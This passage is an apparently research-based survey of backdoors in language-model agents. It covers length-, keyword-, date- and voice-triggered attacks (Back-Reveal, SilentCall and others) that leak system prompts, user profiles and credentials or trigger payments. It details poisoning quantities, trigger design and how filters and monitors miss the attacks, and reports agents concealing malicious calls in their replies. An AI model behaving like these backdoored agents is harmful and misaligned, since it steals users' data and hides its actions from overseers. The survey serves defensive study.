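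Clean training data might also weaken a length trigger, as unbiased examples about Joe Biden weakened the slant in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. In the length-trigger experiment, adding 100 correctly labelled examples that met the length condition reduced the success rate of an exact-length trigger to 78 per cent, but a minimum-length trigger still worked 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary chat data may contain thousands of long requests with normal answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would still work after training on that many.

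The backdoor partly survived further training on an unrelated task. After the researchers fine-tuned the leaking model to sort news articles, it still disclosed its system prompt in about 40 per cent of triggered cases. It sorted news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a company that checked only this score would not notice the backdoor.

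A trigger based on input length gives defences no odd wording to detect. Onion, which deletes improbable words, left the success rate at 90.5 per cent or higher, and the small reduction came from making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, a scanner that searches for suspicious target outputs, missed the backdoor. STRIP, which mixes other text into the input and checks whether the output stays the same, detected it only when the added text took the input past the trigger length. However, a length trigger is much easier to find once someone suspects it. Wen and colleagues suggest sending similar requests of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. A few thousand requests could cover a wide range of lengths, whereas there are trillions of possible three-word phrases.

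### A conversation that grows into the trigger

An ordinary user can set off a backdoor triggered by input length just by continuing a conversation, because the model usually receives the earlier messages along with each new one. If the model then prints the system prompt or the conversation, only that user sees it, so the attack gains nothing unless the text also reaches the attacker.

Wen and colleagues simulated an assistant that could send email. Once the conversation was long enough, the backdoored model's answer was supposed to include a request to email the whole conversation to the attacker. The researchers checked what the model wrote and did not assume that an application would carry out every such request.

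| Length of conversation in tokens | Conversations tested | Requests that contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 75% |

The 75 per cent is 24 of 32 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 87 per cent. The test was also lenient. It counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, even if the rest was cut short or garbled. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that the practical danger depends on how an application handles the model's requests. If the user had to approve each email, for example, an unexpected message to a stranger would probably reveal the attack.

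### Who has to be there

| | Training queries (Zhang and colleagues) | System prompt (Wen and colleagues) | Conversation (Wen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | The publisher of the base model | Someone who supplies fine-tuning examples | Someone who supplies fine-tuning examples |
| Where? | The weights, before release | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning data |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The publisher, posing as a customer | The attacker, with a request of the right length | The user, by continuing to talk |
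| What is gained? | The company's private queries | The operator's instructions | The user's messages, if the application sends the email |

In the first two cases, the attacker has to find the finished product and get access to it. This is easy with a public chatbot but much harder with an assistant that only a company's own staff can use. But the attacker can then choose when to use the trigger and how many answers to collect, and if the trigger is rare enough, ordinary customers may never see anything unusual.

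The attacker needs no contact with the product after the poisoning, so the conversation leak could also affect internal assistants. But it works only if the application can send text out and does so without a check. The attacker can't choose which users it affects, and much of the leaked text may be worthless. If the assistant also keeps user profiles, as in the Back-Reveal experiment, those would be more valuable to the attacker than a single conversation.

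## An assistant that sends out its user's stored data: the Back-Reveal experiment

Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations, such as names, locations and summaries of earlier questions. If the same assistant can open web pages, a backdoor can make it send these facts to an attacker without mentioning them in its answer. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built assistants that do this and named the attack Back-Reveal. The triggers are ordinary words from a particular field, so the attacker never has to send the assistant a message.

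### One question about a mother's medicine

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to help people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, then publishes it. The model gives good advice, and a company downloads it for a support service. The company connects it to three tools: a memory of each user, a web search and a web page reader. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies details such as search terms. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model.

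A user writes that her mother has just started taking donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, and asks about memory care, a kind of residential care. Together, these two terms are the trigger. The assistant then does the following:

1. It asks the memory tool about the user and receives her name, email address and home town.
2. It makes two calls at once. One is a normal web search about the drug. The other opens a page on the attacker's server, at an address that looks like a search of some reference site and contains the user's details in disguised form.
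3. It receives both results. The attacker's page contains genuine information about the drug.
4. It answers the question helpfully.

The data leave in the second step. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a web page sends the site the full address requested, and that websites commonly log these addresses. The attacker therefore only has to read the log to get the data.

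The user is unlikely to notice. According to Zhang and Pei, chat interfaces tend to shorten web addresses or summarise what a tool did, and a user who approves "web search" approves the whole tool without seeing the individual requests.

### What the researchers tested

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open-weight models for three groups of users: livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's, and students of AI. Each trigger consisted of one to five terms from the group's field. One trigger for livestreamers combined "OBS", a popular recording program, with "Twitch", a broadcasting platform. The researchers looked for terms that are much more common in that field than elsewhere and that often occur together.

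For each combination of model, field and trigger length, they sent 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries without it. The general queries came from the Alpaca collection, which Yan and colleagues had used in their experiment on slanted answers. The tools ran in a closed test environment with invented user profiles, so no real person's data leaked.

An attack counted as successful if the model called the memory tool and then sent a request to the attacker's server. The table shows averages over the three fields.

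| Model | Attack success rate, 1 / 2 / 5 words | False activation rate, 1 / 2 / 5 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 94.5% / 95.9% / 98.1% | 1.2% / 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 95.3% / 96.5% / 98.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% / 0.1% |
| gpt-oss (20 billion) | 96.4% / 97.3% / 98.8% | 0.8% / 0.2% / 0.1% |

The success rate for individual combinations ranged from 94.3 to 98.8 per cent. Adding a second word cut false activations to between a quarter and a third of their previous level and made the attack slightly more reliable. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to general questions out of 10, each model lost 0.07 points, which is less than 1 per cent of the score and only slightly more than the variation between runs.

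The success rate may overstate how much usable data the attacker gets. The model itself has to copy the profile into the web address, and could leave something out or garble it. Zhang and Pei's definition of success requires the request to go to the right server, but doesn't require the details in it to be complete or readable.

The false activation rate is also of limited use, because general queries seldom come close to the trigger. A harder test would use livestreaming questions that mention OBS but not Twitch, which a specialised assistant would receive all the time. Khilar tested near misses of this kind, as did Souly and colleagues.

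The training used far more triggered examples than the 250-document attack. For each field, the researchers had GPT-5 write 125,000 of them, 2,500 for each of 50 triggers, and mixed in clean examples. The experiment doesn't show how few triggered examples would be enough, though an attacker who runs the fine-tuning has no reason to keep the number small. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the experiment as strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but no evidence of how common such attacks are.

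### What the rates mean for 10,000 queries

Suppose a general-purpose assistant receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 contain the trigger. With the average rates for the three models, the backdoor would send out data this often:

| Trigger length | Leaks from the 100 triggered queries | Leaks from the 9,900 others | Share of leaks caused by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 95 | 99 | 49% |
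| 2 words | 97 | 26 | 79% |
| 5 words | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The table makes long triggers look better than they are, because it assumes they turn up as often as short ones. Few people use five particular terms in one question. If only one query in 10,000 contained all five, then over 10,000 queries the backdoor would leak about once because of the trigger and about ten times by accident. Zhang and Pei settled on two or three words for their other tests.

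Half of all queries to a specialised assistant might contain a two-word trigger. The backdoor would then leak data about 4,830 times because of the trigger and 13 times by accident. The number of users whose data is leaked therefore depends mainly on how often they mention the chosen words, and an attacker can choose words that the model's intended users can hardly avoid.

A false activation also harms this attacker less than usual. When Back-Reveal misfires, the attacker receives one more profile and the user still gets a good answer, so the user is less likely to complain than if the backdoor had printed gibberish or an absurd claim. The main danger to the attacker is that someone monitoring the network will notice the extra requests.

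That danger is also the reason to use a trigger. If a model sent out data after every question, a cautious developer would probably notice the first time they looked at its network traffic. With a trigger, the developer can try hundreds of general questions and see only an occasional normal search. Questions about the model's own field would set off the backdoor quickly, but a developer who read only the answers would still find nothing wrong.

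### Why filters on retrieved text failed

Assistants that search the web often check the results before the model reads them. A reranker, a model that scores texts by relevance, keeps the best few. A filter may then remove texts that seem to contain a prompt injection. Zhang and Pei tested the attacker's page against seven rerankers and two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. They compared three versions of the page: one with only relevant information, one that also included an open request for the user's details, and one that replaced the open request with a hint.

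| Attacker's page | Reaches the top five results | Also passes NeMo Guardrails | Also passes LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| With an open request for details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| With hints | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The rerankers combined with either filter stopped most pages that openly asked for personal details. But these defences inspect incoming pages, and by the time a page arrives, the request for it has already sent out the user's details. Even a filter that rejected every page from the attacker's server would not undo that leak.

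The filters also search the retrieved text for the harmful instructions of a prompt injection, but in Back-Reveal the instruction is in the model's weights, and the page can be harmless. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well either filter works against the attacks it was designed for. The researchers tested both filters with their default settings and only on retrieved text, not on outgoing requests.

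### Follow-up questions that collect more data

The first request can contain only what the memory already holds, but the attacker's page can lead the assistant to collect more. In one of Zhang and Pei's example conversations, with GPT-5 playing the user, the page about donepezil mentions that the cost of care depends on region and insurance. The assistant then asks where the user lives and how her mother is insured, and passes her answers on with its next request. One turn later, the assistant also has her working hours and email address.

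The user's second message contains none of the trigger words, but the backdoor still activates because the model responds to triggers anywhere in the conversation. The attacker's page supplies more terms from the field, and the assistant repeats them in its answer. The backdoor keeps working until the attacker's server stops including such terms. Filters on retrieved text can interrupt this part of the attack, because it depends on the model reading the page.

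Zhang and Pei estimate that a cooperative user would lose about 7.8 of 10 profile fields, such as age and location, in five turns. This is a calculation from their single-turn results and not a count from actual conversations. It combines the 97.0 per cent average success rate for triggers of two or three words with the chance that the attacker's page reaches the model. With LLM Guard in place, the chance that a turn succeeds is

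*p* = 0.970 × 0.812 ≈ 0.79.

Each successful turn is supposed to reveal two new fields. If the five turns are separate attempts, the expected total is 5 × 2 × 0.79 = 7.9, close to the reported figure. The formula in the paper, however, is

fields leaked ≈ 2 × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵),

which gives only about 5.2. It counts a turn only if all the earlier turns succeeded as well. The paper's appendix on limitations states that the estimate treats turns as independent, which supports the higher figure, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

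The estimates for less cooperative users are no clearer. If there is only a one-in-four chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists, Zhang and Pei expect 0.8 fields to leak in five turns. The printed formula gives 0.5, and treating each turn as a separate attempt would give about 2. At most, one can conclude that between half and four-fifths of the profile might leak if the user answers every question, and much less would leak if the user ignores the questions or changes the subject. Zhang and Pei describe their figures for cooperative users as an upper bound.

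### An attacker who never meets the user

| | First request | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | The publisher of the fine-tuned model | The same publisher |
| Where? | The weights | The weights |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The user, with ordinary words | The assistant, by repeating terms from the attacker's page |
| What is gained? | The stored profile | Whatever the user reveals in reply |

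The attackers who recovered training queries or system prompts had to find the finished product and send it requests. In Back-Reveal, the model's publisher doesn't need to know who has downloaded it, because each affected assistant contacts the publisher's server by itself. The backdoor can therefore work in an assistant that only a company's employees can use, if the assistant has internet access. A rare string would be almost useless as a trigger here, because no employee would type it and the publisher has no way to send it.

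As with the slanted answers about Joe Biden, users set off the backdoor just by bringing up the subject. In Back-Reveal, the attacker also selects the victims by choosing the trigger words. Someone who mentions donepezil and memory care probably looks after an elderly relative, and the assistant's memory may contain details about that person's health, insurance and finances. The attacker can publish a model that targets whichever group has the most valuable data.

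An attacker who publishes the model, however, can't choose an individual victim or decide when the data arrive, and must first produce a model good enough for strangers to adopt. Zhang and Pei fine-tuned their models for research and did not release them, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would download such a model or how soon someone would notice the requests.

### Untested defences

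Zhang and Pei propose four kinds of defence but don't test them. The defences can be judged against the five conditions that *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists for a successful leak: the system can reach a secret, the trigger occurs, the model can act, there is a permitted way out, and someone at the other end can receive and decode the data. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak. For instance, a model on a computer without a network connection can't send anything to its publisher, whatever its weights contain.

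**Outbound allow-lists** keep data from leaving by letting the agent contact only approved sites. In their appendix, Zhang and Pei call such lists impractical for general assistants, which need to search widely. OpenAI adds that an approved site may redirect a request to an unapproved one. A list seems much more workable for a specialised assistant, such as the one for caregivers, which might need only a few dozen medical and government sites.

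OpenAI uses a different check in ChatGPT. The agent may open a page automatically only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' data, has already recorded exactly the same address. The crawler is unlikely to have recorded an address that contains a particular user's email and home town, so ChatGPT would look for another source or warn the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning can show the information that would be sent, and the mechanism also covers searches by its research agent. OpenAI designed the check against prompt injection, but it should also stop a request like Back-Reveal's, because it tests the address regardless of why the model opens it. A company that runs a downloaded model would have to add a similar check to its own software.

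**Inspection of tool-call contents** means checking outgoing requests for long unreadable strings or material from the user's memory. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) provide some evidence for this approach from a different attack, reporting in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a monitor of this general kind caught the backdoor in the SilentCall experiment. However, Zhang and Pei note in their appendix that attackers can disguise data in many ways and that legitimate websites also use unreadable strings, so a strict monitor would raise many false alarms.

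A model can also leak data by hiding it in ordinary-looking text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in their outputs. A recipient who knew the method recovered 87 per cent of the secrets, and over 97 per cent by comparing three outputs. But 32 bits hold only about four letters, so sending a whole profile this way would take a lot of text.

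Provenance checks establish where a model came from before it is installed. Like checksums, they offer little protection when the original publisher is the attacker. Zhang and Pei therefore also recommend scanning models for suspicious tool use, because a model's answers show almost no sign of the leak. For a specialised model, even a simple test might work. A company could fill the memory with an invented profile, ask typical questions from the field and record every outgoing request. If one question in 20 contained a two-word trigger, 60 questions would have about a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one leak.

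### Separating memory from the network

**Separating memory access from network access** disrupts the attack, which depends on using them in sequence. Under this proposal, an agent can't both read a user's private memory and make an unrestricted outgoing request in the same run unless someone explicitly allows it. The surrounding software has to enforce the rule, since a backdoored model could ignore an instruction in its prompt.

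Similar rules already exist for prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent what he called the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it.

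This rule does not fully protect against a backdoored model, because it lets an agent combine private data with outside communication as long as all its inputs are trustworthy. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent that can reach internal systems and change them, but reads only material from vetted authors. Vetting authors helps against prompt injection, which needs hostile text, but not against Back-Reveal, which needs only a question from an honest user. Meta states that its rule does not cover every threat to agents. To adapt it to models of unknown origin, a company could treat the model itself as untrusted content. The agent could then have only one of the other two properties, either private data or outside communication.

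In the caregiver's case, the assistant could first search for information about donepezil without access to her profile. The software would then cut off the network, open the memory and let the assistant write a personal answer. Meta describes a one-way switch of this kind. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't look for care homes near her without her approval, because it would learn where she lives only after losing web access. It would also need a fresh context before its next search, since the old one would still contain what it had read from the memory.

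Keeping each user's memory separate from other users' memories doesn't solve the problem. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that used only 20 triggers to extract 47 per cent of the stored records from agents with isolated memories. The attack worked because the agents included private records in their tool calls.

Separating the memory tool from the network also doesn't protect details that the user types into the conversation. In the example with follow-up questions, the caregiver supplied her mother's insurance information herself, so the assistant could have sent it out without opening the memory. To protect those details, the software has to restrict outgoing requests for the whole conversation.

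## Unauthorised tool calls: the SilentCall experiment

In Back-Reveal, the backdoored assistant misused a tool that only opens web pages. Many agents can also run commands, buy goods or move money, so a hidden tool call can do damage directly. The user may not notice, because an agent's tool calls are separate from its written reply, and most people read only the reply.

### Where an agent can meet a trigger

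An agent works in steps. At step *i*, the model chooses an action *a*ᵢ on the basis of the user's request *q*, its own earlier actions and the observations *o* that its tools have returned:

*a*ᵢ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ₋₁),

where π is the probability distribution that the model has learned. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, used this description to classify backdoors in agents. The trigger can be in the user's request or in an observation, such as a page of search results, and the backdoor can then change the final outcome. A backdoor can also affect only the intermediate steps, for example by sending every translation through one particular tool, while the final answer stays correct.

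In a test of both trigger positions, a shopping agent trained on 50 poisoned examples searched only for Adidas products every time a user asked for sneakers. When the trigger was instead the appearance of Adidas products in the search results, the attack worked 78 per cent of the time.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used more harmful payloads. Their agents downloaded a malicious program when a command contained the trigger, or bought a particular product when they saw it in an online shop. The attack success rate was at least 85 per cent across all three models and three types of task, and the payload never appeared without the trigger. The attack needed at most 500 poisoned examples, but as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

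*BackdoorAgent* (2026) later extended this work to agents with memory. In its tests on GPT-based agents, the trigger persisted in 78 per cent of attacks on memory, compared with 60 per cent of attacks on tools and 44 per cent of attacks on planning.

### One extra call from 2026 onwards

*SilentCall*, which four researchers at the company Armada published in September 2026, tested whether an agent would also avoid mentioning a malicious call. In its threat model, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight agent and publishes it. The victim chooses the agent for its benchmark scores and runs it with command-line access. Users may check each tool call at first, but after a run of correct results they switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

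The trigger is the year in the system prompt, where applications often put the current date. The researchers had language models write 9,455 conversations about software tasks, such as managing databases, and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to storage that the attacker controlled. The two copies were otherwise the same, including the agent's reply to the user. The storage did not exist, so the experiment leaked nothing.

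The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 of these pairs. This took about half an hour on four processors. As controls, they trained the same models on the clean copies alone. They then gave each model 1,000 new requests with a 2026 date and 1,000 with an earlier date.

| Model | Correct tool call without trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Replies that mention the upload |
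|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion, control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

In 96 to 97 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent also made the tool call the user wanted. A second training stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward the hidden call, changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

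The backdoored models had learned not to mention the upload. When shown the same upload and its result, the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned it in over 90 per cent of their replies. The first training stage did not explicitly reward concealment, but the models imitated the replies in its poisoned examples. Those replies came from the clean conversations, in which there was no upload to mention.

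The abstract's claim that no response ever mentions the upload is slightly too strong. The zeros in the table apply when the model always picks the most likely next token. With very random sampling, up to about 0.35 per cent of replies mentioned the upload. The researchers identified mentions by searching for text specific to the payload, so they could have missed a vague remark about backing up some settings.

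Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. Across 18 tests, the average scores of the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, but their unpoisoned control lost seven, so the loss came from the fine-tuning and not from the poisoning.

### What a date changes for the attacker

Unlike a word trigger, a date trigger appears in every request once the chosen year arrives, so every copy of the agent starts to leak data at about the same time. The attacker collects a lot of data quickly, but many operators could notice the uploads at once.

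Before that year, the false activation rate is the attacker's main problem. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and misfires on 0.3 per cent of them would upload credentials about three times a day, and each upload would be visible in the logs. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would behave in 2027, because all the triggered examples were from 2026.

The researchers chose the date because it is simple, and they expect a region, an account or a topic could work too. In October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski demonstrated a backdoor triggered by the presence of a tool rather than by words.

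### Two thresholds from 161 training runs

To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the model made the malicious call on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests.

Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when nearly half of its examples were poisoned. Yet 22 of the 48 runs with a lower share, between 25 and 35 per cent, succeeded, because many of them contained more poisoned examples in total. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for gibberish in pretraining and for several payloads in fine-tuning.

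The agreement has limits. The largest clean dataset in these runs was only four times the size of the smallest, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the size of their fine-tuning datasets a hundredfold. The number needed here is also at least three times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. One likely reason is that the trigger in *SilentCall* is a small change to an ordinary date rather than a conspicuous string. Another is the strict definition of success, under which a model that leaked credentials on 88.6 per cent of triggered requests was a failure.

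The success rate also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their success rates were 23.1, 88.6, 99.6 and 99.7 per cent. Their training losses were almost identical, so a developer who unknowingly trained on this data could not have told from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor. An attacker who publishes the model can test several versions and release one with a working backdoor, but an attacker who poisons someone else's dataset gets a single attempt and may never learn whether it succeeded.

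The second threshold concerns how often models make the malicious call on requests without the trigger. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the call on at most 2 per cent of those requests. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 stayed within that limit.

A likely explanation is that a model can learn to make the extra call before it learns to check the date. Such a model will give the call a probability close to the poisoned share of its training data. In testing, the models always picked the most likely output, so a model like this makes the call on nearly every request once poisoned examples are in the majority. There is reason for some caution about the first threshold for the same reason, because every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had at least 795 clean ones, which kept the poisoned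 examples in the minority.

The total number of clean examples fits the results at least as well as the balance between the two kinds:

| Clean examples | Successful models | Of these, models with at most 2% false activations | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

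Of the 35 successful models trained with at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 kept false activations at 2 per cent or below, compared with 4 of the 28 trained with fewer. This cut-off was chosen after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test. Whether or not it holds, a publisher who controls the whole dataset can easily supply enough clean examples.

### A monitor that reads every tool call

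A backdoored agent can't steal data without making a tool call, even if its reply doesn't mention the upload. The first of the three detection methods in *SilentCall* therefore checks each call before the software carries it out. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels the call safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a larger language model then assesses from the conversation whether the user's request justifies the call.

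The researchers tested this monitor on 10,007 recorded tool calls, of which 3,181 were malicious. The recommended version, with a judge of 2 billion parameters, caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the benign ones. For 10,000 benign calls, that makes

10,000 × 0.0173 = 173 false alarms.

| Version | Malicious calls caught | False alarms per 10,000 benign calls | Average delay per call |
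|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 1,635 | 4 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 73 | 658 ms |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 173 | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano, a commercial model | 100% | 67 | 1,990 ms |

A programmer whose agent makes 500 calls a day would get eight or nine false alarms a day from the recommended version. Whether the real alarms would stand out depends on the trigger. Once a trigger date arrives, nearly every request produces the same suspicious upload, so the repetition would be hard to miss. If only one call in 10,000 were malicious, the real alarm would be mixed in with 173 false ones, and a tired user might approve it along with the rest.

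The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command in different conversations. The classifier had never seen this command, so the test was fair, but the command was not disguised. Back-Reveal's request, by contrast, looked like a search of a reference site, and nobody has tested this monitor on anything similar.

The smallest judge's two errors show how a less obvious payload might get through. In both cases, the user had asked about credentials for the same cloud storage service that the malicious command used. The judge treated the upload as part of the task and cleared a call that the classifier had correctly flagged.

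### Probing the model and measuring its weights

The second method needs only the published weights. The tester runs ordinary requests at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. With two possible outputs, the odds of the less likely one at temperature *T* are

odds at *T* = (odds at 1)^(1/*T*).

An output with a probability of 0.1 per cent at temperature 1 has odds of 1 to 999. At temperature 2, the odds rise to about 1 to 32, or a probability of about 3 per cent. A model that has learned not to make a call before 2026 will therefore sometimes make it early.

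At temperature 2, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of requests without the trigger. The controls made no such call in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2 per cent, a tester who sends about 150 requests has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the call at least once. The tester must still recognise it. The researchers did so by searching for the exact command they had planted. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognise an unknown command, but they did not test this.

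The third method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights from those of the original model. The researchers compared each part of the two models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of weights below *x* in the fine-tuned model and *G*(*x*) is the same share in the original. The largest *D* for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model was 0.0067, or 2.2 times that of its control. For the larger model, the ratio was 1.46. Part of the difference arose because the poisoned models had trained for longer. After equal numbers of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the 1.3 that the researchers use as a warning level.

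This is the least practical of the three methods. The auditor has to train a control model with the same recipe. In the experiment, the researchers also trained the control on the same clean conversations. A model hub would have to rely on the publisher's description of the training, which a dishonest publisher could falsify. The researchers trained only one control of each size, so they could not tell how much the ratio varies by chance.

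The SilentCall experiment also included four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, which did not distinguish the poisoned models from the controls. On one safety test, the poisoned models even scored higher.

### A tampered transcript and an honest agent

An agent can make an unauthorised tool call even if its own weights contain no backdoor. Many voice assistants use one model to turn speech into text and another to act on the transcript. In *You Are the Trigger*, a study from Imperial College London, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the first model and left the second unchanged. The trigger was a particular person's voice, whatever that person said.

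The attacker in this study can fine-tune the speech model, as a dishonest supplier or an insider could, and has a short public recording of the target. The researchers used two minutes of the actor Judi Dench speaking and 18 minutes of artificial speech in her voice. They trained the model first to tell speakers apart, then to change its output only for her. They tested it on real recordings from sessions they had not used for training.

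In the main experiment, the tampered model transcribed Dench's words and added a request to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium, an open speech model from OpenAI, added the request when transcribing 93.2 per cent of her recordings and 1.7 per cent of other people's. A smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes audio directly, did so for 77.4 per cent of hers and 3.3 per cent of other people's. The researchers then gave the altered transcripts to ordinary agents in a simulated bank. The table shows how often each agent made the transfer after receiving the request. It also shows the approximate rate over all of Dench's recordings, which is that figure multiplied by 93.2 or 77.4 per cent, depending on the speech model.

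| Agent | After a request from Whisper | Over all recordings, Whisper | After a request from Qwen | Over all recordings, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |

These averages come from three training runs with at most 32 altered transcripts each, and some varied greatly. GPT-4o's rate with Whisper, for example, had a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points. Dench was also the only target in the bank test, and she seems to have been a favourable one. On the easier task of replacing the transcript with a fixed phrase, the tampered Whisper model succeeded on 90.2 per cent of her recordings but on only 50 to 68 per cent of those of four other actors. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies reduced the rate for Dench to 53.2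 per cent, so the attack might be less reliable in telephone banking.

The monitor from *SilentCall* would probably have trouble detecting this attack. Its judge checks whether a call fits the user's request, and in the altered transcript the user appears to have requested the transfer. The agent has the same problem, so Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends that voice agents confirm payments through a separate channel.

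The speech backdoor was easier to remove than to detect from the transcript. According to Help Net Security, further training on clean audio almost eliminated it from Whisper, even without recordings of the target. The Qwen model kept a good part of its backdoor after the same training. In the earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, clean fine-tuning had hardly any effect, and the attack still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time.

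That result may reflect the small amount of clean data. Wang and colleagues used 30 per cent of the original examples for each task. The shopping task had only about 350 examples in the version that Yang and colleagues used, so the clean set would have been about a hundred. The models and payloads were also very different, so the success with Whisper does not guarantee that retraining would clean a backdoored agent.

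### Who makes the call happen

| | Shopping agent (Yang and colleagues) | Credential upload (*SilentCall*) | Bank transfer (Krčo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | Whoever creates the training data or trains the agent | The publisher of the agent | Someone who can fine-tune the speech model |
| Where? | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning data, and so the weights | The speech model's weights |
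| Who supplies the trigger? | The shopper, or the shop's search results | The application, by stating the date | The target, by speaking |
| What is gained? | Sales for one brand | Passwords and access keys | Money |

None of these attackers has to contact the agent after planting the backdoor, but they differ in how precisely they can choose their victims. A date trigger affects everyone who still runs the agent in the chosen year. A voice trigger can target one wealthy or powerful person, but only if that person uses a system with the tampered speech model. The attacker would therefore need to know which product the target uses, or work for the company that supplies it.

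## Triggers planted outside the model: hidden instructions and poisoned documents

In nearly all the backdoors described so far, someone altered a model's weights, either directly or through the training data. A keyword can also unlock hidden behaviour in an unaltered model. The attacker puts the harmful text in an application's standing instructions, in a document the model consults or in its memory of past tasks. NIST's definition of a backdoor excludes these attacks, but the researchers who developed them call them backdoors, and users would see little difference.

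### A rule hidden in a customised assistant

OpenAI lets people build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by describing in ordinary language what the assistant should do. Other people can use a GPT but can't read its instructions. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest builder could do by adding one conditional rule to the instructions. In their scenario, a company connects the assistant to its own software, for example to sort news or reviews.

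The rule has three versions, each of which forces a label the builder chose. In the word version, the rule applies to any text that contains a rare string. In the syntax version, it applies to sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as one beginning with "when" or "if". In the semantic version, it applies to a whole topic, for instance by labelling all world news as negative. The model must recognise the topic before it can apply this last version, so the instructions require it to name the topic first and then the sentiment.

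The researchers tried the rules on six models and five collections of texts. The table shows attack success rates for news articles. The ranges cover different choices of topic and label.

| Model | Word | Syntax | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 97–100% | 88–94% | 68–95% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 69–94% | 89–97% | 60–98% |
| Mixtral (47 billion) | 82–95% | 72–97% | 71–99% |
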